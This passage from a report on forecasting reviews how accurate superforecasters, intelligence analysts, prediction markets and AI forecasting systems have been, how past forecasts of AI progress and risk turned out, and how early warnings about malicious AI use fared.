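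The average forecast came 76 days before the question closed. Accuracy falls as that interval grows, even for the best forecasters. According to the Hindustan Times, a 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell what would happen from what wouldn't 300 days ahead about as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead, an advantage of about eight months. Nobody really knows how quickly that advantage fades after the first year. The near-random five-year forecasts of Tetlock's experts don't show this, because they came from different people answering different questions.

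### The Canadian analysts

Unlike volunteers in a forecasting tournament, intelligence analysts usually can't choose which questions to answer. Few agencies track how their forecasts turn out, but Alan Barnes did so when he ran a division of the Canadian government's intelligence assessment staff that covered the Middle East and Africa. His analysts had to use fixed phrases for probability and record the number each phrase stood for, such as 10 per cent for "very unlikely".

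Barnes and the psychologist David Mandel checked 1,514 of the division's forecasts, made over about six years, against what happened. Mandel reports in Policy Options that 94 per cent of the forecasts were on the correct side of 50 per cent, excluding the few at exactly 50. The forecasts were very well calibrated, meaning that events happened about as often as the stated probabilities implied. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

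The analysts' calibration error was small and came mainly from underconfidence. They gave likely events probabilities that were somewhat too low, and unlikely events probabilities that were somewhat too high. The underconfidence was strongest on the harder questions and on those that mattered most to policy. Mandel attributes it to fear of being wrong on something important. An agency that keeps records can correct for underconfidence. If events its analysts rated 80 per cent likely have happened 90 per cent of the time, it can report 90 per cent when they say 80.

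These results look much better than those of Tetlock's experts, but Tetlock and Mellers doubt that the two studies are comparable. Of the Canadian forecasts, 59 per cent looked less than six months ahead and 96 per cent less than a year. The questions may also have been easy. On more than half of them, the analysts scored 0 or 0.01, which requires being nearly certain of the correct outcome. A weather forecaster can get good scores more easily in Phoenix, where the weather seldom changes, than in St Louis. For the Canadian study, experts rated how hard each question was, but only after the events, when many outcomes look more obvious than they did beforehand.

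The objection rules out any claim that intelligence analysts are better than academics. It is weaker against the narrower finding that one division gave its customers well-calibrated answers to the questions it faced. The best teams in Tetlock and Mellers's own tournament had Brier scores similar to the Canadians' over similar periods, so the Canadians' scores are at least believable. It is unclear whether other agencies do as well, because most of them don't keep the records.

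The division also kept the numbers internal, so customers saw only the words. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reviewed about a decade of the Canadian research and again found that the forecasts were accurate but underconfident. But they were substantially less accurate if readers interpreted the words in their own way.

### Did a prediction market beat the analysts?

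In a prediction market, people buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, so the share price is a collective estimate of the event's probability. US intelligence agencies ran one for their own staff, using points instead of money. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, turned statements from 41 intelligence reports into 99 questions and posted them on this market. The reports gave few numerical probabilities, so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probabilities they implied. The market's probabilities were off by 30 percentage points on average, compared with 42 for those inferred from the reports.

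Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, drew a different conclusion from the same data. The readers had also given their own forecasts before opening a report.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecast, before reading the report | 0.194 |
| Readers' estimate of what the report implied | 0.252 |
| Readers' own forecast, after reading the report | 0.150 |

Five people working separately therefore roughly matched the market. Mandel also showed that readers' interpretations of a report were strongly related to their existing beliefs. The poor score attributed to the reports could therefore come from the analysts who wrote them or from readers' guesses about what the reports meant. He proposes a cleaner test, in which analysts and market participants answer the same questions and the analysts may give numerical estimates.

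Until somebody runs that test, the study can't show whether the market has better judgement than the analysts. It does show that the reports conveyed probabilities poorly. For 22 of the 83 questions with two or more readers, the readers' estimates of the probability a report implied differed by at least 50 percentage points, and a minister would have had the same trouble interpreting it. The readers still apparently learned something from the reports. In 37 cases a reader moved away from the report's apparent conclusion after reading it, and in 32 of those the new forecast was more accurate.

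The forecasts from both the reports and the market were also overconfident. The reports seemed to give 24 events a chance of around 70 per cent, and eight of them happened. The market rated 15 events that highly, and four happened. The Canadian analysts had been underconfident, so no single correction would work for every agency.

### What rounding costs

In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately estimated that a group of Cuban exiles had about a 30 per cent chance of toppling Fidel Castro. They wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which Kennedy took to mean that the odds were good. Some analysts still avoid numbers because they think world politics is too uncertain for precision. If they are right, rounding a forecast should not make it less accurate.

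Friedman and colleagues tested this by rounding each tournament forecast to the middle of a broader range and scoring it again. The table shows how much the rounding worsened the Brier score on the median question.

| Rounded to | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The seven official American phrases | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| Seven equal ranges | 1.2% | 10.2% |
| Three levels, like low, moderate and high confidence | 7.3% | 54.7% |
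| Two levels, like "we judge that it will" or "will not" | 22.1% | 141.7% |

The losses are largest for superforecasters partly because their errors were so small to begin with. If a forecaster gives 2 per cent to an event that doesn't happen, the squared error is 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 7 per cent, the middle of the lowest of seven equal ranges, multiplies that error by about 12, but only to 0.005. The official phrases add little error on this measure, so preventing misunderstandings like Kennedy's is as much a reason to use numbers as improving accuracy is.

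The lowest range of probabilities matters most for warning, since the chance of a disaster usually falls there. For all forecasters together, rounding every forecast under about 14 per cent to 7 per cent slightly improved the median score, so most people who forecast 1 per cent seem not to know enough to be that precise. The same rounding made superforecasters' median score in that range about a third worse, which shows that they could tell a 1 per cent chance from a 7 per cent one, at least over a few months. A minister who is told that the chance of a catastrophe is 1 per cent should therefore find out who made the forecast.

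### AI forecasters catch up

An AI forecaster is usually a language model with software that makes it search for news, break a question into parts and combine several estimates. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares such systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices and counts of armed clashes, and half from prediction markets and similar platforms. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that superforecasters were still modestly ahead.

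By July 2026 superforecasters had lost their lead over AI systems on ForecastBench. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that a system from Cassi AI and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Harford gives later scores on the benchmark's scale, where 100 is perfect and always forecasting 50 per cent earns 50. The typical superforecaster scores 68.9, the best AI system 68.8, the general public 62.8 and ordinary language models a little over 61.

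Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores date from July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. Discussion and updating are normally a large part of how they work. The institute itself says that its adjustment for the different questions grows less reliable over time, and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

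A separate problem is that both the people and the AI systems could see a recent market price for each market question. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reanalysed 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market. None demonstrably beat it after allowing for the number of tests, though Cassi and the superforecasters came closest. Parity on these questions mostly means that the people and the AI systems were about equally good at using a price that others had worked out, and a warning analyst facing a new danger has no such price.

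The forecasting site Metaculus runs a more recent comparison, in which professionals and bots (automated forecasters) answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four professionals still finished above every individual bot in summer 2026.

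On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth among the hundreds of entrants in this seasonal forecasting contest, which is open to people and machines. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best forecasters. One question was whether a hantavirus outbreak would reach at least five people who had not been passengers on a particular ship. The Hindustan Times reports that the winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

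None of these contests is conclusive alone, but their results agree. On questions about the next few months, the best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best people, and much cheaper. A forecast from a team of superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week. FutureSearch, a new AI forecasting company, produces one in ten minutes for a few dollars.

### A 2025 report, eighteen months on

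In April 2025 the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, and Britain's Alan Turing Institute published *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025), an assessment of AI for warning of wars, coups and other political crises. It concluded that no AI system could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints, mainly because such events are rare and the data on them are patchy, and because many of them depend on the decisions of individuals, who may be impulsive or secretive.

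They recommended a large and expensive data project. Agencies would first collect consistent records of conflicts, ideally tens of thousands, then build a set of specialised models, and eventually run a simulation of everything that makes a conflict more or less likely. They thought better data, rather than more AI research, would solve many of the technical problems.

That last judgement no longer holds, at least for ordinary political questions. The systems that caught up with superforecasters were mostly general language models that read the news, and one man built the winner of the Metaculus Cup in his spare time without any new database of conflicts. The report also treated the output of AI models as raw data for an analyst, not as finished judgements. That was reasonable in 2025, but an agency that did the same now on a question about the next three months would be discarding a forecast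 that is probably as good as its best analyst's. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Mantic, another forecasting company, has already worked for the British government.

Balakrishnan and colleagues thought AI would be especially useful for working out what might happen just after a shock, above all in places that intelligence agencies seldom watch. This has become practical sooner than the three phases in their report implied. An AI forecast takes ten minutes, so an analyst can ask a hundred questions about a coup on the morning it happens.

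An AI forecaster that matches superforecasters still can't predict flashpoints reliably, because superforecasters can't either. A score of 69 on a scale from 50 (chance) to 100 (certainty) is closer to chance. Decisions that leaders have not yet made also remain hard to predict. Balakrishnan and colleagues compare the task to forecasting a forest fire, where one can track the dry wood and predict the fire's path without knowing when somebody will strike a match. This describes strategic warning well, but the models they found that look years ahead mostly rank countries by risk. Such rankings add little for ministers when the difference is already well known, as it is between Niger and Denmark.

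### Rare, new and distant harms

A good record on short, well-defined questions is weak evidence of accuracy in forecasting the harms that most need a warning. One reason is that these records cover short periods. The tournament forecasts looked 76 days ahead on average, and the Metaculus Cup lasts four months. Forecasters improve by learning that they were wrong, and someone who forecasts ten years ahead gets perhaps three chances to learn this in a career. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, thinks people still forecast better than AI over periods of years, but competent AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this rigorously. Developers can test an AI on past events by giving it only older data, but *AI forecasting in 2026* cautions that such tests are error-prone because information about the outcome often leaks to the model.

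More capable AI systems may not greatly extend how far ahead useful forecasts can be made. Weather forecasts become random after about 15 days because the atmosphere is chaotic, and political forecasts may have a limit too. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* gives about a 70% chance that AI will far outperform the best human forecasters, but nobody yet knows how much of any improvement would be in long-range forecasts.

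Forecasts of rare disasters are also hard to evaluate because the Brier score penalises overestimating and underestimating a danger equally, and gives a world war the same weight as a by-election. Tetlock and Mellers remark that an analyst whose only mistake was about World War III should not expect public acclaim. The score also records only whether an event happened in time, while strategic warning is about the level of a threat. Tetlock and Mellers imagine a question on whether Chinese and Japanese forces will have a fatal clash in the East China Sea by some date. If no clash occurs by then, the forecaster who gave the higher probability gets the worse score, even if the two navies came close to battle and that forecaster understood the danger better.

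AI systems also lose their main advantage when they forecast new kinds of harm. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, attributes much of the systems' success to speed. They can support almost every part of a forecast with past cases and detailed analysis that would take a person a week to produce. But even a fast search will find few past cases for the first attack of its kind. Both people and AI systems have also been unusually bad at forecasting progress in AI itself.

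Governments also need answers to conditional questions, which forecasting tournaments seldom include, such as how much fraud would fall if banks held large transfers for a day. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Answers to conditional questions are hard to check because history can't be rerun. The institute is therefore trying out a strategy game, Freeciv, in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

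A forecast also requires someone to think of the question. In early 2026, a forecaster could have given a good estimate of the probability that one company's AI agents would break into another company's systems by August, but only if asked. AI systems have begun to write forecasting questions as well as answer them, which may help, though tournaments don't score whether a question was worth asking.

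Forecasters are better at near-term questions, so an agency concerned about a distant harm can ask them about its indicators. It could ask whether an open-weight model will pass a particular hacking test by March, and whether insurers' payouts will rise by June, instead of asking for the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack by 2035. Forecasters would build up a record on such questions within a year or two. But their accuracy would be useful only if the analyst is right about how the indicators lead to the harm, and scores on near-term questions can't test that.

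## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress and its risks been?

Since 2022, most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI systems would improve. Forecasts of what people would do with those systems have been too high in some cases and too low in others, and hardly any forecasts of serious harm can be checked yet. Small errors can matter a lot for warning, because a government that expects a danger a year later than it arrives may have no time to prepare.

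### Forecasts of older technologies

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) checked forecasts that named the year of an event. It counted a forecast as successful if the error was no more than 30 per cent of the time between the forecast and the predicted year, so a forecast made in 2000 for 2010 could be up to three years off and still count. By this standard, 38 to 39 per cent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 per cent of longer-range forecasts did.

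Fye and colleagues examined nine features of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were best at predicting when something would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would happen. The forecast dates were too early about as often as they were too late.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found much higher accuracy. They took 81 forecasts for 2020 from five 1990s sources, one of them a novel, and had ten senior US Army scientists rate from 0 to 1 how far each had come true. The average rating was 0.76.

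Kott and Perconti used a more lenient test than Fye and colleagues. It required only that a technology exist somewhere in the developed world by 2020, even as a tested prototype. Suppose someone predicted in 1995 that a weapon would exist by 2020, and it appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as a success, but Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure because it was off by 15 years and their margin would have been seven and a half.

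A bigger problem for warning is that Kott and Perconti did not count the technologies that forecasters failed to predict, though they acknowledge that missing a technology is as serious as wrongly predicting one. Even if all of an analyst's forecasts come true, they give poor warning if they omit the weapon that does the damage.

Forecasts about sensing, computing and communication scored 0.87, compared with 0.65 for those about weapons, vehicles and armour. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) describes a similar gap. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. A panel later judged fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely, but about 80 per cent of those on computers and communications. Albright suggests that the computing forecasts did better because computing was already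 improving steadily in 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend. That is some reason to expect forecasts of AI to do better than forecasts of aircraft, but applying any of these figures to a new forecast would be unwise. A further study of old long-range forecasts, commissioned by the foundation Open Philanthropy, was also difficult to learn from.

### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares recent forecasts, including Todd's own, with what had happened by October 2026. Todd, a commentator on AI, sits on a forecasting panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. He concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. He finds that company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since developments they expected in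 six months took six to 18 months.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, higher than most) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that models complete 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
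| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (AI researchers) | September 2026 |

The last forecast comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median was out by 28 years. Todd did little better, giving a 7 per cent chance that it would happen by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted it in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". But most of the more cautious forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

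Todd's count is weaker evidence than it may appear from the table. He chose which forecasts to include, and some of his own were informal statements that he had to interpret afterwards. The finding that almost everyone was too cautious also supports a view he has argued for since early 2025, that AI could match humans within a few years. The errors are also correlated, because better reasoning raises scores in both mathematics and programming.

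The date of the count matters too, because a forecast can prove too low before its deadline but can't prove too high until the deadline passes. Todd predicted that the leading companies' revenue would reach a rate of $225 billion by the end of the year. He suspects this was too optimistic, but it can't be counted as a miss until January. Counting before the deadline therefore makes forecasters look more cautious than they were.

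### Forecasts for 2025, scored when the year was over

Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people had forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. The median forecasts were much closer to the actual outcomes than those in Todd's table.

| Test | Score at the time | Median forecast | Score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.10 | 1.13 |
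| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 41% |

The people in this survey expected AI to score 40 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2025. Todd made his forecast in August 2025, with months of extra evidence, but expected only 32 per cent by the end of 2026. He was still more optimistic than most of his panel.

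A likely reason is that different people took part. The organisers recruited mainly through their newsletter and social media, and nearly three quarters of respondents said they had some experience in AI. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. But belief in fast progress can't fully explain the result, because respondents who expected such machines to arrive later predicted the test scores about as accurately as those who expected them sooner. Perhaps people who follow AI closely had noticed how fast scores were rising.

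Forecasts were furthest off on Cybench, the test most closely related to a harm. Epoch AI read some participants' reasons and found that many had simply said the test looked hard, without extending the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because such scores would attract scrutiny. A low forecast of the published score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the forecaster expected AI models to be weak at hacking.

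Participants also gave a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high", which it did. That alone doesn't make 30 per cent a bad forecast. But many participants wrote that they did not expect models to give non-experts meaningful help in creating such a threat, and OpenAI's rating reflects a judgement that its models could.

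Participants also made a large error in forecasting revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an out-of-date starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that the correct one, with growth at the high end of their expectations, would still have produced a forecast of only about $19 billion. In contrast, participants overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, forecasting 2 per cent when the actual figure was about 0.6 per cent.

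### The 2022 tournament

The tournament in which experts and superforecasters disagreed widely about human extinction also had questions with earlier deadlines. It had 169 participants and ran from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 of the 172 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

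Four of the questions were about AI. Three concerned test scores, and one asked when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent. Across the four questions, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 per cent to what happened, and experts gave 24.6 per cent.

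The superforecasters probably got all four forecasts wrong because they misjudged how fast language models would improve. If the four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would put the chance of all four occurring at about 1 in 32,000. Four questions are too few to show that AI experts are better forecasters in general. Across all 38 questions, experts working in their own field and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

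By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity also cost much more than either group forecast. Physical plants take years to build, whereas a company can release a better AI model everywhere on the same day.

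Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's forecast, but it still did not beat extending the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no link between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about catastrophe. A minister therefore can't settle the argument over extinction by asking who did best on the questions resolved so far.

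### Two errors about biology

In a 2025 study, forecasters made the even more serious error of not knowing what existing models could do. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports estimates from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent. The estimate rose to 1.5 per cent under several hypothetical conditions, one of which was that an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. The experts thought that capability was years away, but testing showed that models already had it.

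The experts' own reasoning therefore implied a present risk closer to 1.5 per cent a year than to 0.3 per cent. Neither number has much evidence behind it, and it will take a long time to find out which is better, because a decade without such an epidemic is likely under both. The chance is 97 per cent if the annual risk is 0.3 per cent and 86 per cent if it is 1.5 per cent.

Forecasters made the opposite error about how much AI models would help with practical laboratory work. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete the three core tasks of the 2025 laboratory trial with AI models, and how many would without them.

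| | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work but made the least accurate forecasts, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. Superforecasters, who had been too cautious about AI in the 2022 tournament, were the most accurate here. The comparison between groups is rough because there were only 17 virologists.

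Three months after the first survey, 65 of the participants answered again, knowing the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 made no change and nine raised theirs. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. That modest change seems reasonable, because the trial tested novices who worked for eight weeks with models that are now old. Participants said they would put the risk at 0.7 per cent if a later trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed.

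### Dates for general AI

The most influential AI forecasts concern the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Sarma and colleagues define as systems able to do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Language models drafted most of their 2026 RAND review of published work, and the researchers checked it. The review's main criticism is that no forecast of AGI's arrival has ever come true, so nobody has a record of predicting it successfully. In an earlier analysis of 95 predictions, experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from old forecasts that had already failed.

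There is no evidence on how to weigh AI researchers' knowledge of the technology against superforecasters' skill at forecasting. Sarma and colleagues add that the most influential mathematical models of AI progress come from single teams or individuals, and that other researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results or check the code for errors.

The wording of a question can also affect a forecast more than the evidence does. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but expected the full automation of labour only by 2116. Employers may not use a machine as soon as it exists, but a 69-year gap seems too long for that to be the full explanation. The two dates were also 13 and 48 years earlier, respectively, than those in a survey from the year before.

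Forecasts can also affect their own accuracy. Gordon Moore's observation that computer chips improve at a steady rate became a target for the chip industry, which helped it come true. A prediction that AGI is near might attract the money to build it sooner, or lead to laws that delay it. Sarma and colleagues recommend using such forecasts to build scenarios and decide what to prepare for, instead of arguing over exact dates. They also want more forecasts of intermediate milestones, which people can check in a year or two. The scored tests of 2025 show that this is practical.

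The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has changed its forecast dates repeatedly. Its April 2025 scenario had AI overtaking human researchers in 2027. By the start of 2026, its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median forecast of late 2029 for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved this to mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

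The November change is based largely on an estimate by METR's evaluators that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). They also guessed that AI itself caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside the company. But Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published version to protect its trade secrets, so outsiders can't check the estimate. An Anthropic co-founder agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to say by how much.

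In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at less than half. He also criticises forecasters for reacting so strongly to METR's report when the companies had been describing their pace for months. If that criticism is right, the dates jumped in November because forecasters had been too slow to move them earlier.

### An essay from 2021

Kokotajlo also wrote one of the most successful long-range AI forecasts, "What 2026 Looks Like", in August 2021. He assessed it in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had predicted that by 2025 developers would care less about making models bigger and more about letting them work longer before answering, in teams that check each other's work. He predicted that useful AI assistants would arrive in 2026. His estimate that hundreds of millions of people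 would talk to chatbots by then was too low. He also predicted no effect on economic growth.

Kokotajlo's predictions about politics were much worse. He expected AI propaganda and censorship to grow until Western liberals and conservatives used separate sets of technology. He says he was probably wrong, though he points out that people who run covert propaganda don't publish their results. He also overestimated how fast companies could build chip factories. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* adds two timing errors. He predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in 2024 and that an AI would play the negotiation game Diplomacy well in 2025, but both happened in 2022.

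The essay is impressive, but it is a selected case. Many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and readers returned to this one because so much of it came true. Kokotajlo says he was somewhat lucky with the exact years. He asked what the obvious next step would be once each technology existed. This method can work well for predicting engineering but seems to work less well for predicting what governments and political parties will do.

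### Why forecasts of capability have been too low

Superforecasters may have been too cautious about AI largely because they start from the base rate and change it only slightly. This habit gives the right answer to most political questions, because in most years most governments survive and most borders stay where they are, but it produces large errors about something that doubles every few months. Anchoring on base rates cannot explain all of their errors, because the same superforecasters were too optimistic about hydrogen.

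Forecasters who extend a trend have to decide which one to extend. Greenblatt (2025) noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the length of task AI could handle was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about every 210 days over the longer run. After one year, AI could handle tasks about 6.5 times as long at the faster rate and about 3.3 times as long at the slower one. Todd says that he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, and that the new trend continued.

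Todd also misread the scores. On many tests, progress looks slow at the bottom of the scale and fast in the middle. An improvement that raises a score from 2 to 4 per cent is about as large as one that raises it from 10 to 20, but Todd had tended to expect a rise from 10 to only 12.

Forecasters have also expected progress too soon. In August 2025, Greenblatt corrected one such error. He had thought there were good arguments that models would by then complete eight-hour programming tasks half the time, but they could not. Someone who moved every forecast earlier after each impressive release would have been wrong that summer. It is safer to write down in advance what result would justify a new date, and then change the date when that result arrives.

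An older base rate may also mislead if AI now does much of the work of improving AI, because it describes years when people did nearly all the research. Forecasts based on it would then underestimate the pace of progress even if they used past data perfectly. Any figure for the size of this effect depends on METR's estimate and others like it.

### Capability, spread and harm

Forecasts have underestimated AI capabilities most where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and hacking contests. In August 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, reviewed ten of her own forecasts from that January on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), and her results were more mixed. Progress in mathematics was well ahead of her expectations, while AI-made video was roughly on schedule. She could not find a clear case of an AI organising a child's birthday party without help, and organising a wedding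 for 100 guests was still far beyond AI's abilities. Overall, she thinks AI reached her milestones 30 to 50 per cent faster than she had predicted. But she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which also tend to be easier for AI.

Forecasts of AI's spread are harder to summarise because their accuracy depends on the measure. Forecasts of revenue and of AI's use at work were too low, while forecasts of little effect on the whole economy were right. Both can be true because people can pay for a tool before it makes them much more productive. Sarma and colleagues cite a trial in which experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools from early 2025, yet believed that the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. Counting users would have overstated the benefit, and counting criminals who use AI could similarly overstate how much it helps them.

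Sceptics have been more accurate about harm than about capability. Fears of mass AI propaganda were exaggerated, and forecasters overestimated how much models would help novices in a laboratory. But few forecasts of harm can be checked yet, and most of those that can concern models that are now out of date. OpenAI's higher risk rating is the company's judgement of what a model could help someone do, so it doesn't show whether forecasts of harm were right. Even a perfect forecast of test scores would not be enough to predict harm, which also depends on attackers and defences.

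### What a one-year error does to lead time

A one-year error matters little in a forecast for 2050 but can use up most of the lead time in one for 2029. Suppose that in January 2027 a water company expects attackers to be able to break into its control system from January 2029. A new system takes 18 months to install, so the company seems to have six months to spare. If attackers are ready a year early, in January 2028, the company will be exposed for six months if it started work immediately and for a year if it waited six months.

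If the forecast is wrong by a year in the other direction, the company pays for the new system earlier than necessary and may miss a better one, which is a real loss but a different kind from a city without water.

The attackers' tools would also be better than the company had planned for. A defence designed for the models expected in January 2028 would face those expected in January 2029. At the pace Lyptus Research has measured since 2024, the length of the hacking tasks that models can handle grows more than fourfold in a year.

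Even a forecast that met the standard of Fye and colleagues could be too inaccurate for this company. Thirty per cent of two years is about seven months. If the attackers arrived seven months early, the company would be about a month late even if it had started work the day it received the warning.

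## Which past warnings about AI came in time, and which did not?

People have been warning about AI-enabled hacking, faked political content and faked sexual images of real people for long enough that we can check how useful the warnings were. For each harm, this section covers who warned of what, how specific the warnings were, what happened, how much lead time the warnings gave, and what anyone did in response.

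### The 2018 report on malicious use

In February 2017, specialists in AI, computer security, drones and counterterrorism met in Oxford to discuss how people might use AI to do harm. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) set out the conclusions a year later. It covered only technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years, that is, by early 2023.

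Brundage and colleagues mainly argued that software able to research victims and write to them would let criminals send convincing, personalised emails on a large scale. Criminals could already send the same crude email to a million people, or study one person and write something that person would believe, but studying a victim took too much skilled labour to do a million times. Brundage and colleagues expected the change to bring in more attackers, more attacks, and victims who had not been worth the effort before. They also expected people to fake voices, search for software flaws automatically and build hacking tools that respond to what defenders do.

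Most of this has since happened, but the report gave no probabilities, so an official with a limited budget in 2018 could not have learned from it what to prepare for first. The scenarios were illustrations, and the researchers warned that some might not be possible within five years. In one, criminals in eastern Europe get hold of AI tools for finding software flaws, and tens of millions of people pay a €300 ransom to get back into their phones and laptops. In another, a cleaning robot carries a bomb to a finance minister.

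The researchers also asked AI developers to consider assessing the risks of their work before publishing it, and to consider letting people use a system without giving them a copy. The leading American companies now do both with their best models. It is hard to say how much of this is due to the report, since a company that sells access to a model also has commercial reasons not to give copies away. But two of the 26 authors, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, worked at OpenAI when it tried a cautious release a year after the report, and both later helped found Anthropic.

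### Two British assessments

In October 2023, the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* warned that AI could enable cyberattacks but noted that AI agents at the time often got stuck in loops. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that helps protect British computer systems, then published two assessments that used the official scale of probability words. These assessments were much more specific than the 2018 report about which attackers would benefit, at what stage of an attack, and by when.

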